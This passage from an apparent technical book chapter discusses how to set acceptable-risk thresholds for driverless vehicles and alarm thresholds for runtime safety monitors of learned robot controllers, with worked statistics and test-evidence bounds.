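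The reserve in the table only partly addresses the problem of unidentified hazards. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the engineer Philip Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen (2024) criticise industry standards for concentrating on specifically identified hazards and for assuming that a human supervises the vehicle. A team can set aside a fifth of its budget for hazards it has not thought of, but it cannot know beforehand whether a fifth is enough.

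### As low as reasonably practicable

A company that has met a fixed risk target has no further reason to improve, even if a cheap sensor would halve the remaining risk. British safety law requires whoever creates a risk to justify any part of it that they could remove. They may leave out a precaution only if its cost in money and effort is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The Court of Appeal set out this test in 1949, after the roof of a mine roadway fell on a miner. Engineers call it ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable".

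Suppose a sensor would cost a fleet £500,000 a year and prevent one death every ten years, or £5 million for each death prevented. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, an ordinary cost–benefit test would reject the sensor. ALARP might well require it, since a cost of two and a half times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The test of whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) matters most between these two limits.

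The main difficulty is knowing when a developer has done enough. In established industries, an assessor can look at what good companies already do. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) acknowledges that AI has no generally agreed good practice for safety, and that AI methods differ greatly from those in conventional safety standards. The institution recommends precaution where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is real, and it allows developers to argue for safety from first principles, though two competent assessors could still disagree about such an argument.

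### No worse than the system replaced

Comparing a new system with the existing one avoids having to decide how many deaths are tolerable in the abstract. People already live with the risk of human driving. If driverless cars are no riskier, replacing human drivers with them does not increase the total harm, and banning them would not reduce it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving driverless vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations within the vehicle's operating conditions. A driverless vehicle with the same overall risk as a manually driven one would therefore pass.

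The regulation gives the widely reported figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation only as an example, in a footnote to Annex II. The Commission derived it from accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. The annex requires each manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria, taking into account, where available, accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of technology. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but left both the definition and the footnote unchanged.

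In guidance from the Commission's research centre, Ciuffo and colleagues stress that the figure describes road transport as a whole. They suggest closer comparisons, such as robotaxis with taxis and automated valet parking with ordinary parking. They also allow manufacturers to count deaths per kilometre or per trip.

The choice of unit matters because an hourly limit allows slower vehicles more deaths per kilometre. At 15 km/h, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is 6.7 deaths per billion kilometres, while at 60 km/h it is 1.7. A slow shuttle could therefore kill four times as many people on the same route as a fast one and still meet the same hourly limit. Slides by Koopman (2023) put the US death rate in 2019 at 1.10 per 100 million miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about three times the European figure.

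The weakness of this principle is that nobody chose the current level of road deaths, and the European Union aims to halve it between 2021 and 2030. In comments on the draft regulation, the European Transport Safety Council asked for a standard that is higher than today's, covers serious injuries as well as deaths, and becomes stricter over time. It also objected to letting manufacturers define the criteria, although it recognised that approval authorities would have to assess and approve them.

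Ciuffo and colleagues partly agree that progress is needed. They say it may be good practice to raise the standard over time, but their guidance is voluntary. The case for letting manufacturers choose the criteria is that they know their vehicles' operating conditions, and that suitable official data often don't exist. But a company that chooses its own comparison has a reason to pick an easy one, and the lack of official data makes this harder for an authority to notice.

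The Commission was stricter about automated valet parking. Under the 2026 amendment, a car that parks itself must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its direction of travel, regardless of how well human drivers do. These cars may not exceed 30 km/h, which makes the rule more realistic than it would be on a motorway.

### Which human driver

The average driver is a low standard in some respects, because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Driving drunk is illegal, so it seems odd to give a machine credit for being safer than people who do it. On this view, a machine that replaces a driver should meet the standard of competence and reasonable care that the law expects of drivers.

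Koopman's figures show how much this could matter. Of the 36,096 people who died on US roads in 2019, 28% died in crashes that involved alcohol, 26% in crashes that involved speed, 9% distraction and 2% drowsiness. Some crashes involved several of these, so the share that involved none lies between 35% and 72%. With the same mileage, the death rate without such driving would be between 0.39 and 0.79 per 100 million miles. A fleet with a rate of 0.9 would be 18% safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one. (This is a rough estimate. Removing the miles that impaired drivers cover would raise the careful driver's rate somewhat.)

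Roads and equipment can distort the comparison just as much. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, note that deaths per mile in Pennsylvania are about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A driverless fleet that kept to the safest roads could therefore look much safer than the state average without driving any better.

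A car's other safety features can offset the danger added by its self-driving software, an effect that has been called a risk subsidy. Suppose a new car has automatic emergency braking, which most older cars lack. Its self-driving software could make it more dangerous than it would be with a person driving, yet the car could still be safer than the average vehicle. Goodall estimated that early users of one automation feature crashed about 11% more often with it on than with it off. Even so, people said these cars were much safer than the US fleet as a whole.

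The careful-driver standard is hard to apply because nobody has a reliable crash rate for such drivers. Engineers can instead ask whether a careful person would have avoided a particular crash. Waymo has a model of an attentive driver for this purpose. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, considers the model too simple because it covers only what happens once a conflict is visible. A careful driver might have slowed down earlier, on seeing a chaotic crowd. Examining crashes one at a time also leaves out every crash that the machine avoided and a person would not have, so it can't replace a comparison of overall rates.

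Being slightly safer than a human driver may not satisfy the public either. According to Koopman and Widen, Liu and colleagues found in 2018 that people might tolerate driverless cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

### What an average can hide

The car industry calls the requirement to be no worse than human drivers a positive risk balance. Koopman agrees that driverless cars should meet this requirement but argues that it is not enough. He asks readers to imagine that every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He does not expect this to happen, but he argues that few people would accept it despite the lower death toll, so people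 must care about more than the total number of deaths.

In a less extreme case, robotaxis might eliminate all deaths among their passengers but triple those among pedestrians. The United States had 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, so tripling them would give 22,566. If everyone else travelled safely in robotaxis, total deaths would still fall by about 44%. Such cars would seem to meet the European definition, which considers the overall risk to occupants and other road users. The same regulation forbids prioritising the lives of occupants over those of people outside the vehicle, but that rule covers how a car handles an emergency and doesn't limit how deaths are divided between the two groups over a year.

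Pedestrians in this example take on more risk while other people get the ride. Those who judge the cars by average risk can answer that the cars would save more than 17,000 lives a year, and that those lives matter as much as anybody's. How convincing this is depends on the alternatives. If the cars could protect pedestrians by driving more slowly in towns, the developer has no good reason to leave the danger in place. If no safer version is possible, a rule that no group may be worse off would keep the cars off the road, and the people they would have saved would die.

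In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman also described cars that halve the number of deaths but repeatedly hit emergency vehicles because flashing lights confuse their vision software. An unusual crash is no worse for the victim than a familiar one, but a developer can often prevent a repeated crash with a known cause, so an ALARP test would probably require a fix. Because the cars share software, one fault can affect hundreds of them at once, and a fleet's past average may be a poor guide to its safety after the next update. European rules require driverless vehicles to detect emergency vehicles and respond appropriately, whatever their average safety.

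Koopman and Widen add a legal argument. A court does not excuse a driver who kills somebody by running a red light just because the driver has saved lives on other occasions, and they see no reason to excuse a computer driver, or its manufacturer, because of its good statistics. They also want safety figures to include crashes for which the other driver was legally to blame. For example, a robotaxi that brakes for no apparent reason may be hit from behind twice as often as a human driver without ever being at fault.

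Koopman proposes a set of minimum requirements rather than a single score, and a fleet must meet all of them. Besides a positive risk balance, he wants driverless cars to drive defensively, follow the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to, and avoid conduct for which a person could lose their licence. They should have no defects that would justify a recall, cause no substantial increase in risk to any identifiable group, and conform to industry safety standards. They should also not make the transport system as a whole more dangerous, for example by drawing people away from safer public transport.

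A set of requirements can catch problems that any single requirement would miss. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. There might be no specific defect to recall, but the roads would probably be more dangerous than they are now.

Supporters of rapid deployment accuse critics like Koopman of demanding perfection. He replies that he sets each requirement only at "good enough", and that developers may stop improving once they have met them all. This is a fair answer, but a fleet could save many lives and still fail one modest requirement. Koopman accepts that society may at first save somewhat fewer lives than it could.

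His rule about groups also needs a more precise definition. If an analyst makes 20 independent group comparisons, each with a 5% chance of wrongly showing an increase in risk, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A regulator would have to choose the groups in advance and decide how large an increase counts.

Much of Koopman's essay also concerns what the public will accept, which is different from what it ought to accept. A headline about schoolchildren may turn people against a technology that protects most of them, so a prediction of public anger isn't by itself a moral argument. His stronger points, about who bears the risk and whether the developer could have avoided it, don't depend on public reaction.

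### A decision by the people exposed

These calculations can't settle how much a pedestrian's extra risk should count against a passenger's safety. One response is that the people who bear a risk should decide whether to accept it, particularly if others get most of the benefit. A child who walks to school beside a robotaxi hasn't chosen to be exposed to it, whereas its passengers chose to ride. The Austin school district sought that kind of say when it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school.

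This is hard to apply literally, because a single objector could then keep any vehicle off a public road. People may also fear a new technology more than the evidence warrants. The people it would save don't know who they are, so they can't speak up for it.

The usual compromise is for elected governments and public regulators to set the threshold. They can consult the people exposed to the risk, publish the threshold and answer for it. The European Transport Safety Council wanted roughly this when it asked authorities to set acceptable safety levels. Koopman similarly wants those affected to have a say in both the measures and the thresholds. Consultation doesn't replace the other principles, since people still need estimates of the risk and something to compare it with.

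### The cost of waiting

A strict limit can lead to more deaths if it delays a system that is safer than the one in use. Koopman and Widen credit a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves with popularising the idea that driverless cars should be allowed as soon as they are 10% better than human drivers.

Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country. Driverless cars that are 10% safer are ready now, and a version that is 50% safer will be ready in five years. If the first version replaced all human driving at once, it would save 100 lives a year, or 500 before the better version arrived. The table changes one assumption at a time.

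| Assumption | Result compared with waiting five years |
|---|---|
| Everything goes as planned | 500 lives saved |
| Driverless cars replace only 5% of driving | 25 lives saved |
| The first version is really 10% more dangerous than people | 500 more deaths |
| Convenient rides increase total driving by 15% | 175 more deaths |
| A scandal delays the better version by two years | 300 more deaths |

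In the last row, the first version still saves 500 lives in five years. But it then stays in use for two more years in place of the better one, which would have saved 400 more lives a year.

The argument for early deployment therefore needs more than a system that is better on average. Somebody must know that it is better, and it may not be possible to show this before the cars have driven very long distances. The cars must also mostly replace human driving, rather than replacing walking and public transport or adding new trips. Early crashes must not set the technology back by much.

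However, a reader of Koopman's essay pointed out that extra trips also have value for the people who make them, and that society doesn't impose a 40 mph limit on motorways even though it would save lives.

Some people would go further and accept cars that are worse than human drivers for a time, if this led to much safer ones sooner. This would expose today's road users to extra risk for the benefit of future ones, which Koopman and Widen call ethically controversial. The future benefit is also less certain than the present harm.

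A regulator can reduce the harm from both mistakes by allowing only a small deployment at first. European rules have allowed driverless vehicles since 2022 on condition that no type exceeds 1,500 registrations a year. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for ten hours a day, they would operate for about 5.5 million hours a year. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, that is about one death every two years. If the true risk were ten times as high, there would be five or six deaths a year, which is a serious failure but far fewer deaths than the same error would cause across a whole country's traffic. In its 2026 amendment, the European Commission considered it appropriate to start lifting the cap with automated valet parking, where the cars move slowly.

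## Setting the level at which a monitor raises an alarm

A cap on the number of vehicles limits the total harm a bad controller can do, but it doesn't stop individual deviations. To stop those, operators run a second program, called a runtime monitor, alongside the learned controller. The monitor computes a score at every step. When the score passes the alarm threshold, the monitor warns a person or hands control to a fallback controller.

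### What a monitor scores

Some monitors score how unfamiliar the input is. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) used a drone as a stand-in for an air taxi and camera software to look for people on the landing site. Their monitor checks the drone's altitude, speed, camera angle and position against the declared operating conditions. It also compares properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images.

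Other monitors score the action. In *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025) trained a neural network to estimate how likely a robot's movement is, given its surroundings. The monitor in *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) instead predicts the probability that a run will end in a safety violation, using the controller's own estimates of the reward that each available action will bring.

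### Balancing missed deviations against false alarms

A lower alarm threshold catches more deviations but causes more false alarms. Suppose a monitor gives the probability p that a deviation is about to begin. Let C_M be the cost of missing a deviation and C_F the cost of a false alarm, and assume that a correct alarm always prevents the deviation at no cost. Staying silent then costs p × C_M on average, and raising an alarm costs (1 − p) × C_F. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

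p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

The invented bus monitor held the car whenever it estimated at least a 0.3 probability that the bus was still loading. That threshold is right only if illegally passing a loading bus is 2.3 times as bad as waiting needlessly. A threshold of 0.1 is right if passing is nine times as bad. An operator who considers it a thousand times as bad should hold the car at any probability above about 0.001.

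Many scores are not probabilities, so the operator also has to know how common deviations are. Divide the operating time into short windows, and let r be the share of windows that lead up to a deviation. With the threshold at h, let M(h) be the share of those windows in which the monitor stays silent, and F(h) the share of all other windows in which it raises an alarm. The average cost per window is

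K(h) = r C_M M(h) + (1 − r) C_F F(h).

Raising h a little adds missed deviations in proportion to f₁(h), the density of scores before a deviation, and removes false alarms in proportion to f₀(h), the density at other times. If higher scores always make a deviation more likely, the cost is lowest where the two effects balance:

f₁(h) / f₀(h) = (1 − r) C_F / (r C_M).

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in ordinary windows and on 3 before a deviation. One window in 1,000 leads to a deviation, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The best threshold is then 2.27, as the figures for a million windows show.

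| Alarm threshold | Missed deviations (out of 1,000) | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 67 | 66,700 | 73,400 |
| 2.27 | 233 | 11,600 | 34,900 |
| 3.00 | 500 | 1,350 | 51,300 |

Even at the best setting, the monitor misses almost a quarter of the deviations, and only about one alarm in 16 is genuine. If deviations became ten times as common, or ten times as harmful to miss, the best threshold would fall to 1.50. The best setting may also miss more deviations than the acceptance threshold allows. If the operator can accept only 100 missed deviations per million windows, they need either a better monitor or an alarm threshold of about 1.72, which gives 43,000 false alarms.

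### From steps to hours

A monitor that raises a false alarm in 0.1% of steps is right in 99.9% of ordinary steps, which sounds excellent. At 20 steps a second, it produces

0.001 × 20 × 3,600 = 72 false alarms an hour.

If the controller deviates once an hour and the monitor catches it, one alarm in 73 is genuine.

A common remedy is to raise an alarm only after several high scores in a row. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) suggest this in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* for continuous streams of data, where a single wrong output may not change what the machine does. If the monitor's errors at different steps are independent, the probability of three in a row is one in a billion, and false alarms fall from 72 an hour to one in about 14,000 hours. Waiting for three high scores delays the alarm by two steps, or 0.1 seconds.

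Errors are seldom independent, because whatever confuses the monitor usually lasts more than a twentieth of a second. Suppose low sun causes the errors, and each false high score has a 90% chance of being followed by another at the next step. The 72 false scores then come in about seven clusters averaging ten scores each, and most clusters last at least three steps. The rule would still produce nearly six false alarms an hour, about 80,000 times as many as if the errors were independent. The rule can also miss short deviations, such as the robot arm's 500 N blow, which produces only two high readings at 20 steps a second.

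### Counting unusual actions

Wenger and colleagues compared three rules for judging a robot from the scores of its individual movements. In their simulations, groups of 3 to 20 robots spread out over an area so that each could watch its own part. In each test run, one robot was an impostor that used one of five strategies to try to gain sole control of a particular spot. The normal robots followed a hand-written algorithm, but the monitor learned only from examples of their movements, so the same method could be used on a learned controller.

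The simplest rule flags a robot after one movement with a likelihood below a threshold. If 5% of normal movements fall below it and movements are independent, a normal robot has a 92% chance of at least one such movement in a run of 50. The second rule counts the unlikely movements. With k of them among n movements, and f for the share of normal movements that are this unlikely, it flags the robot if the binomial probability

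C(n, k) fᵏ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

is below 5%. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k movements from n. For 50 movements and f = 5%, it takes six unlikely ones. The third rule averages the logarithm of the likelihood over all movements and flags the robot if the average is too low.

Only the averaging rule kept wrongly flagged robots below the 5% target, and it caught at least 80% of the impostors of each type. The binomial rule may have missed the target because it assumes that movements are independent, while a robot in an awkward corner may make several unlikely movements in a row. The binomial rule was slightly better at catching impostors that made many odd movements, but it was unsuitable for catching an impostor that reported false positions until it reached its spot. The other robots then saw a single impossible jump, which adds only one to the count however extreme it is, but can greatly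 lower the average.

As printed, the binomial rule uses the probability of exactly k unlikely movements, so it would also flag a robot that made no unlikely movements in 60. This did no harm here because no run lasted longer than 50 movements, but using the probability of k or more would be safer. The averaging rule lets a flagged impostor clear itself by behaving normally for a while. Results were similar in 206 runs with real robots, though the smaller area made the false jumps shorter and the averaging rule missed some of them.

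### A threshold from successful runs

Wenger and colleagues tuned their thresholds on 100 simulations of normal behaviour, which gives no guarantee about the next run. Conformal prediction, the method that Thumm and colleagues used to size the safety spheres around a person's joints, can provide one. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, applied it to learned controllers for a surgical robot, in simulation and on synthetic tissue. Their monitor scores how far the camera image differs from what it would expect in a successful run after the same commands. They set the alarm threshold as follows:

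1. Collect N successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Sort these N peaks from lowest to highest.
4. Choose α, the acceptable chance of a false alarm in a successful run, and use the peak at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, rounding up to a whole number.

With 19 successful runs and α = 5%, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. A new successful run brings the total to 20. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, each has a 1 in 20 chance of containing the highest peak. The new run therefore sets off an alarm with a probability of at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores. This 5% applies to the whole run, not to a single step, because the method uses peaks. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues,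 2025) describes this use of the peak as simple but conservative.

The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineers might have collected. For any one set, there is a 14% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10%. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many failures the monitor will catch. With a camera on the robot's wrist, Huang, Cai and colleagues detected 95.6% of 320 failed runs and had false alarms in 2 of 80 successful ones. Over four trainings of the monitor, the detection rate averaged 93.4% and the false-alarm rate 4.7%. With a fixed camera, the monitor raised no false alarms but missed more than half of the failures.

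### Two thresholds and a referral

An operator may also want to limit other errors, such as the share of anomalies missed, or to send doubtful cases to a person. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to other errors by choosing a threshold that keeps the expected loss on new data at or below a chosen limit, α. It sets only one threshold, and the loss must never rise as that threshold becomes more cautious.

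*Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) extends a procedure called Learn then Test to set two thresholds. Its monitor watches equipment rather than a controller. It scores infrared images of a solar plant's receiver, where mirrors concentrate sunlight to heat molten salt. The monitor classifies an image as normal if it scores below the lower threshold and as anomalous if it scores above the upper one. If the score falls between them, the monitor abstains and an expert decides.

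The procedure starts with images that experts have labelled and a grid of threshold pairs. For each pair, the software measures the chosen risk, for example the false-alarm rate, and calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the true risk were above α. Testing many pairs makes a lucky result likely, so a pair passes only if its p-value is at most δ divided by the number of pairs. With 210 pairs and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.0005. Among the pairs that pass, the software picks the one with the lowest sum of missed-anomaly, false-alarm and abstention rates. If none passes, the monitor abstains on every image.

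The guarantee is that the true risk is no higher than α, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Estievenart and colleagues set both α and δ to 0.1. This is stronger than the conformal guarantee in one respect, since it limits how often a calibration set can produce a bad threshold. But the p-values rely on the images being independent, and pictures taken a few minutes apart on the same day are not. The team also used the calibration images to decide when to stop training the model, which weakens the guarantee further.

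Even so, the false-alarm rate stayed under control during five months of data from one plant and six from another, with few abstentions. That is better evidence than the theorem alone, at least for those two plants. A model trained on one plant performed worse on the other, so an operator would need new calibration data for each site. The final choice of thresholds also gives the three rates equal weight, so an operator for whom a missed blockage is especially serious should change the weights.

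### Adding up small signs

A threshold on single scores can overlook a score that stays slightly too high for a long time. The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy, the cumulative-sum test, in 1954. Let xₜ be the score at step t, in standard deviations above its normal average. Starting from zero, the monitor computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds h. The allowance k, usually half the rise that the operator wants to detect, makes the sum drift back to zero in normal operation. The operator then chooses h to give an acceptable average time between false alarms.

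Suppose the monitor runs 20 times a second, k is 0.5, and the operator will accept one false alarm every ten hours on average. A standard approximation for independent, normally distributed scores gives h ≈ 11.6. If the score rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the alarm comes after about 1.2 seconds. A monitor that tested each step separately would need a threshold of 4.7 standard deviations for the same false-alarm rate, and would take about seven minutes on average to detect the rise. The single-step threshold is faster for a sudden jump of five standard deviations, usually needing one or two steps while the sum needs three.

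The guarantee covers only the average time between false alarms. If that average is ten hours, there is a 55% chance of at least one false alarm in an eight-hour shift. The guarantee also depends heavily on the normal scores not changing. A harmless rise in the scores of a tenth of a standard deviation, perhaps from a new light bulb, cuts the average from ten hours to a little over one. If successive scores have a correlation of 0.5, the average falls to less than a minute. An operator should therefore check the time between false alarms on long recordings of normal operation before relying on the formula.

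### When conditions change

All these methods assume that future data resemble the calibration data. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption for monitors that read the internal activations of vision-language-action models to predict whether a run will fail. The paper sets conformal thresholds on ordinary runs, then tests the monitors on a real robot with clutter, new objects, different lighting and other changes.

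Rajaprakash and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect monitor. With one controller, π0, the monitor scored 0.41. Calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. Adding runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data raised the monitor's score to 0.54, still below the score for calling every run a failure. With a second controller, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 for calling every run a failure. These scores are averages over nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, so a monitor with a well-chosen threshold might do better. The researchers acknowledge that the added runs don't restore the conformal guarantee.

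Vardal and colleagues had earlier built a monitor to recognise bad conditions directly. They added five levels of haze and five of blur to 4,110 pictures of speed signs and measured an existing sign reader's accuracy on each of the 25 combinations. Where accuracy was at least 70%, they labelled the images as fit for normal driving. Between 40% and 70% the car would have to slow down, and below 40% it would have to stop or hand over to a person. They then trained a second network to recognise these three categories from a single image, and it was right 92% of the time.

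This approach ties the alarm to the learned component's performance, which is more useful than a general measure of strangeness. The result is weak evidence about real fog, because the training and test sets contained differently degraded copies of the same pictures, with the same artificial haze and blur. The 70% level was only an illustration, and a car that misread three signs in ten would hardly be fit for normal driving.

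Simple limits on operating conditions can also work well. Torens and colleagues made twelve flights, eleven of them over mannequins on the ground, and deliberately flew some too high, too fast or with the camera tilted. Over all flights, 74% of the software's detections were correct and it found 51% of the mannequins. Within the declared conditions, 96% of its detections were correct and it found 87% of the mannequins. The monitor needed only a few sensors and fixed limits to distinguish flight within those conditions from flight outside them. Stricter limits would probably improve detection further, but would leave the pilot without the software's help more often.

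Another option is a threshold that moves with the conditions. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simulated car a safety budget for each run. Every action has a cost, which in traffic depends on how close the car comes to other vehicles. With Rₜ for the remaining budget and T − t for the remaining steps, the highest permitted cost is roughly

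τₜ = g × Rₜ / (T − t),

where g is at most 1 and shrinks in dense or fast-changing traffic. If the proposed action costs more than τₜ, the monitor replaces it with a safer one. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps and g = 1, the threshold starts at 0.1. If the car has spent 8 after 50 steps, it falls to 0.04.

The total stays within the budget as long as the cost estimates are right and an action under the threshold is always available. But unused budget raises the threshold. A car that has used only 2 of its budget of 10 by the last step may use the other 8 on a single action, 80 times the threshold at the first step. To prevent single dangerous actions, a designer would have to add a fixed upper limit.

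Tomashevskiy reports that adding a monitor with an adaptive threshold to a controller reduced the average collision rate in four driving tasks from 8.2% to 0.7%. This comparison doesn't show that an adaptive threshold is better than a fixed one. Some of the data also look wrong. In the merging task, the car without a monitor had collision rates of 0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254 in three kinds of changing traffic, and its minimum distances from other vehicles were 12.31, 19.92 and 25.41. The leading digits match in each pair, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

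A threshold can instead vary with the stage of the task, since scores may naturally rise at some stages, for example when a gripper touches an object. Huang, Cai and colleagues tried this with their wrist camera. False alarms fell from 2.5% to zero, but detection also fell, from 95.6% to 87.5%. For a monitor that scored the spread of the controller's planned actions, the change increased missed detections and raised false alarms from zero to 17.5%.

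### Warning time

An alarm helps only if it leaves enough time to prevent the harm. A measure in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) rewards early detection. If DT is the fraction of a failed run that has passed when the alarm sounds, the measure is

½ × (average of 1 − DT over all failed runs + share of successful runs without an alarm),

with DT = 1 for a failure that the monitor misses. A monitor that catches 80% of failures, each halfway through the run, and leaves 90% of successful runs alone scores 0.65. One that sounds immediately in every run has a perfect detection time but scores only 0.5.

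A fraction of a run can still give a misleading impression of the time available. Zolfagharian and colleagues tested SMARLA on 1,000 runs of each of three simulated tasks. It detected all 99 violations in balancing a pole on a cart, all 132 in driving a weak car up a hill, and 40 of 59 in driving on a motorway. SMARLA averages the estimates of many decision trees and puts an interval around the average. The researchers compared alarms based on the upper end of the interval, the average and the lower end. For each rule, the table gives the average number of steps left before the violation and the number of false alarms.

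| What must reach 50% | Pole on a cart | Car on a hill | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the interval | 105 steps, 11 false | 74 steps, 2 false | 3.1 steps, 46 false |
| Average estimate | 96 steps, 2 false | 63 steps, 1 false | 2.9 steps, 40 false |
| Lower end of the interval | 83 steps, 0 false | 51 steps, 1 false | 3.0 steps, 38 false |

Zolfagharian and colleagues recommend using the upper end, which gave noticeably earlier warnings in the first two tasks but a few more false alarms. On the motorway, an average of 45% of the run remained after the alarm, but that was only about three decisions, and in the worst case one. More than half of the motorway alarms were false, even though fewer than 5% of safe runs set one off. The runs continued after each alarm, so the experiment doesn't show whether intervening would have prevented the crashes.

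The surgical monitor detects failures that have already begun. Its alarms came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure started, but the delay ranged from 0.07 seconds for simulated blood on the lens to 3.4 seconds when a needle started in an unusual place. Huang, Cai and colleagues counted a failure as detected even if the alarm came near the end of the run. An operator should count only alarms that leave time to act. If the robot needs half a second to withdraw and the tissue tears two seconds after the failure starts, an alarm at 1.6 seconds comes too late and should count as a miss.

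### Testing on deviations the monitor has not met

A monitor trained on examples of failure may recognise only those kinds of failure, so its test should include others. Huang, Cai and colleagues trained and calibrated a monitor only on successful runs, so all 20 kinds of failure in their test were new to it. They caused 230 of the 320 failures on purpose, for instance by opening the gripper or moving the tissue, and the monitor caught 98.7% of these. It caught only 87.8% of the 90 failures that the controller produced by itself. Staged failures are easier to collect, but a test that contains only these will probably make a monitor look better than it is.

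Engineers should choose the alarm threshold before the test. If they choose it afterwards, they fit it to the failures in the test, and the measured detection rate will usually be higher than the monitor would achieve on other failures.

### Alarms that people stop heeding

Vardal and colleagues warn that operators may ignore a monitor with many false alarms, or turn it off, though they did not measure this. For example, if an operator responds to 60% of alarms, a monitor that catches 99% of deviations prevents at most 59% of them. A monitor that catches only 85% could prevent 81% if the operator responds to 95% of its alarms. A false alarm therefore does more harm than the interruption alone, because it makes people less likely to respond to the next alarm. An operator who leaves this effect out of C_F will set the alarm threshold too low.

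Automatic intervention avoids the problem of inattention, but it can make a false alarm dangerous, for example if a car brakes hard in front of a lorry. A monitor whose score hovers around the threshold may also switch control back and forth. Torens and colleagues note that the aviation standard for such monitors, ASTM F3269, leaves the switching thresholds to the designer. They suggest several warning levels before the aircraft leaves its operating conditions, so that the pilot has time to prepare. In their design, a warning light comes on when the monitor rejects an image, a counter shows how many images it has rejected in the last 30 seconds, and the pilot can always see the camera picture.

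## How much evidence shows that a threshold is met

Some deviations get past even a good monitor, so an operator has to show that the rate of these deviations is below the acceptance threshold. The recorded rate alone isn't enough to show this, because many dangerous robots would also work for one afternoon without a failure and have a recorded rate of zero.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose a controller fails in each run with probability p, independently of the other runs. It then completes N runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Let β be the chance of being misled that the operator will tolerate, such as 5%. Setting (1 − p)ᴺ equal to β and solving for p gives the highest failure probability that is still compatible with the clean record:

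p ≤ 1 − β^(1/N).

After N independent trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability p at confidence 1 − β is about ln(1/β)/N when p is small. This is about 3/N when β is 0.05. Likewise, after T hours of continuous operation without a failure, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 3/T failures per hour.

A 95% confidence bound means that a controller with a failure probability above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. The 95% is not the probability that this particular controller is safe, which also depends on what was known about it before the test.

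*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) applied the bound to a simulated warehouse robot that had to reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 metres from a worker crossing its route. A language model had chosen the robot's controller from a menu of designs. The robot met the requirement in all 30 test runs, but the bound shows only that its failure probability is no more than 9.5%.

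To show a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ per run, an operator needs 2,995 runs without a failure. To show a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, they need about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is 342,000 years for one machine running non-stop, or 342 years for a thousand machines.

The test also rejects many good controllers. One that fails once in 10,000 runs, ten times better than required, has only a 74% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. One that is twice as good as required has a 22% chance. To reject fewer of them, an operator can decide in advance to accept one failure in about 4,700 runs, or two in about 6,300.

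Testers have to decide in advance how many runs to do. Suppose a team patches the controller and restarts the count after each failure, but the patches make no real difference. A controller with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing at each attempt, and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals assume a sample size chosen before anyone looks at the data. It instead uses intervals that stay valid whenever the tester stops, which takes somewhat more runs.

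### 275 million miles

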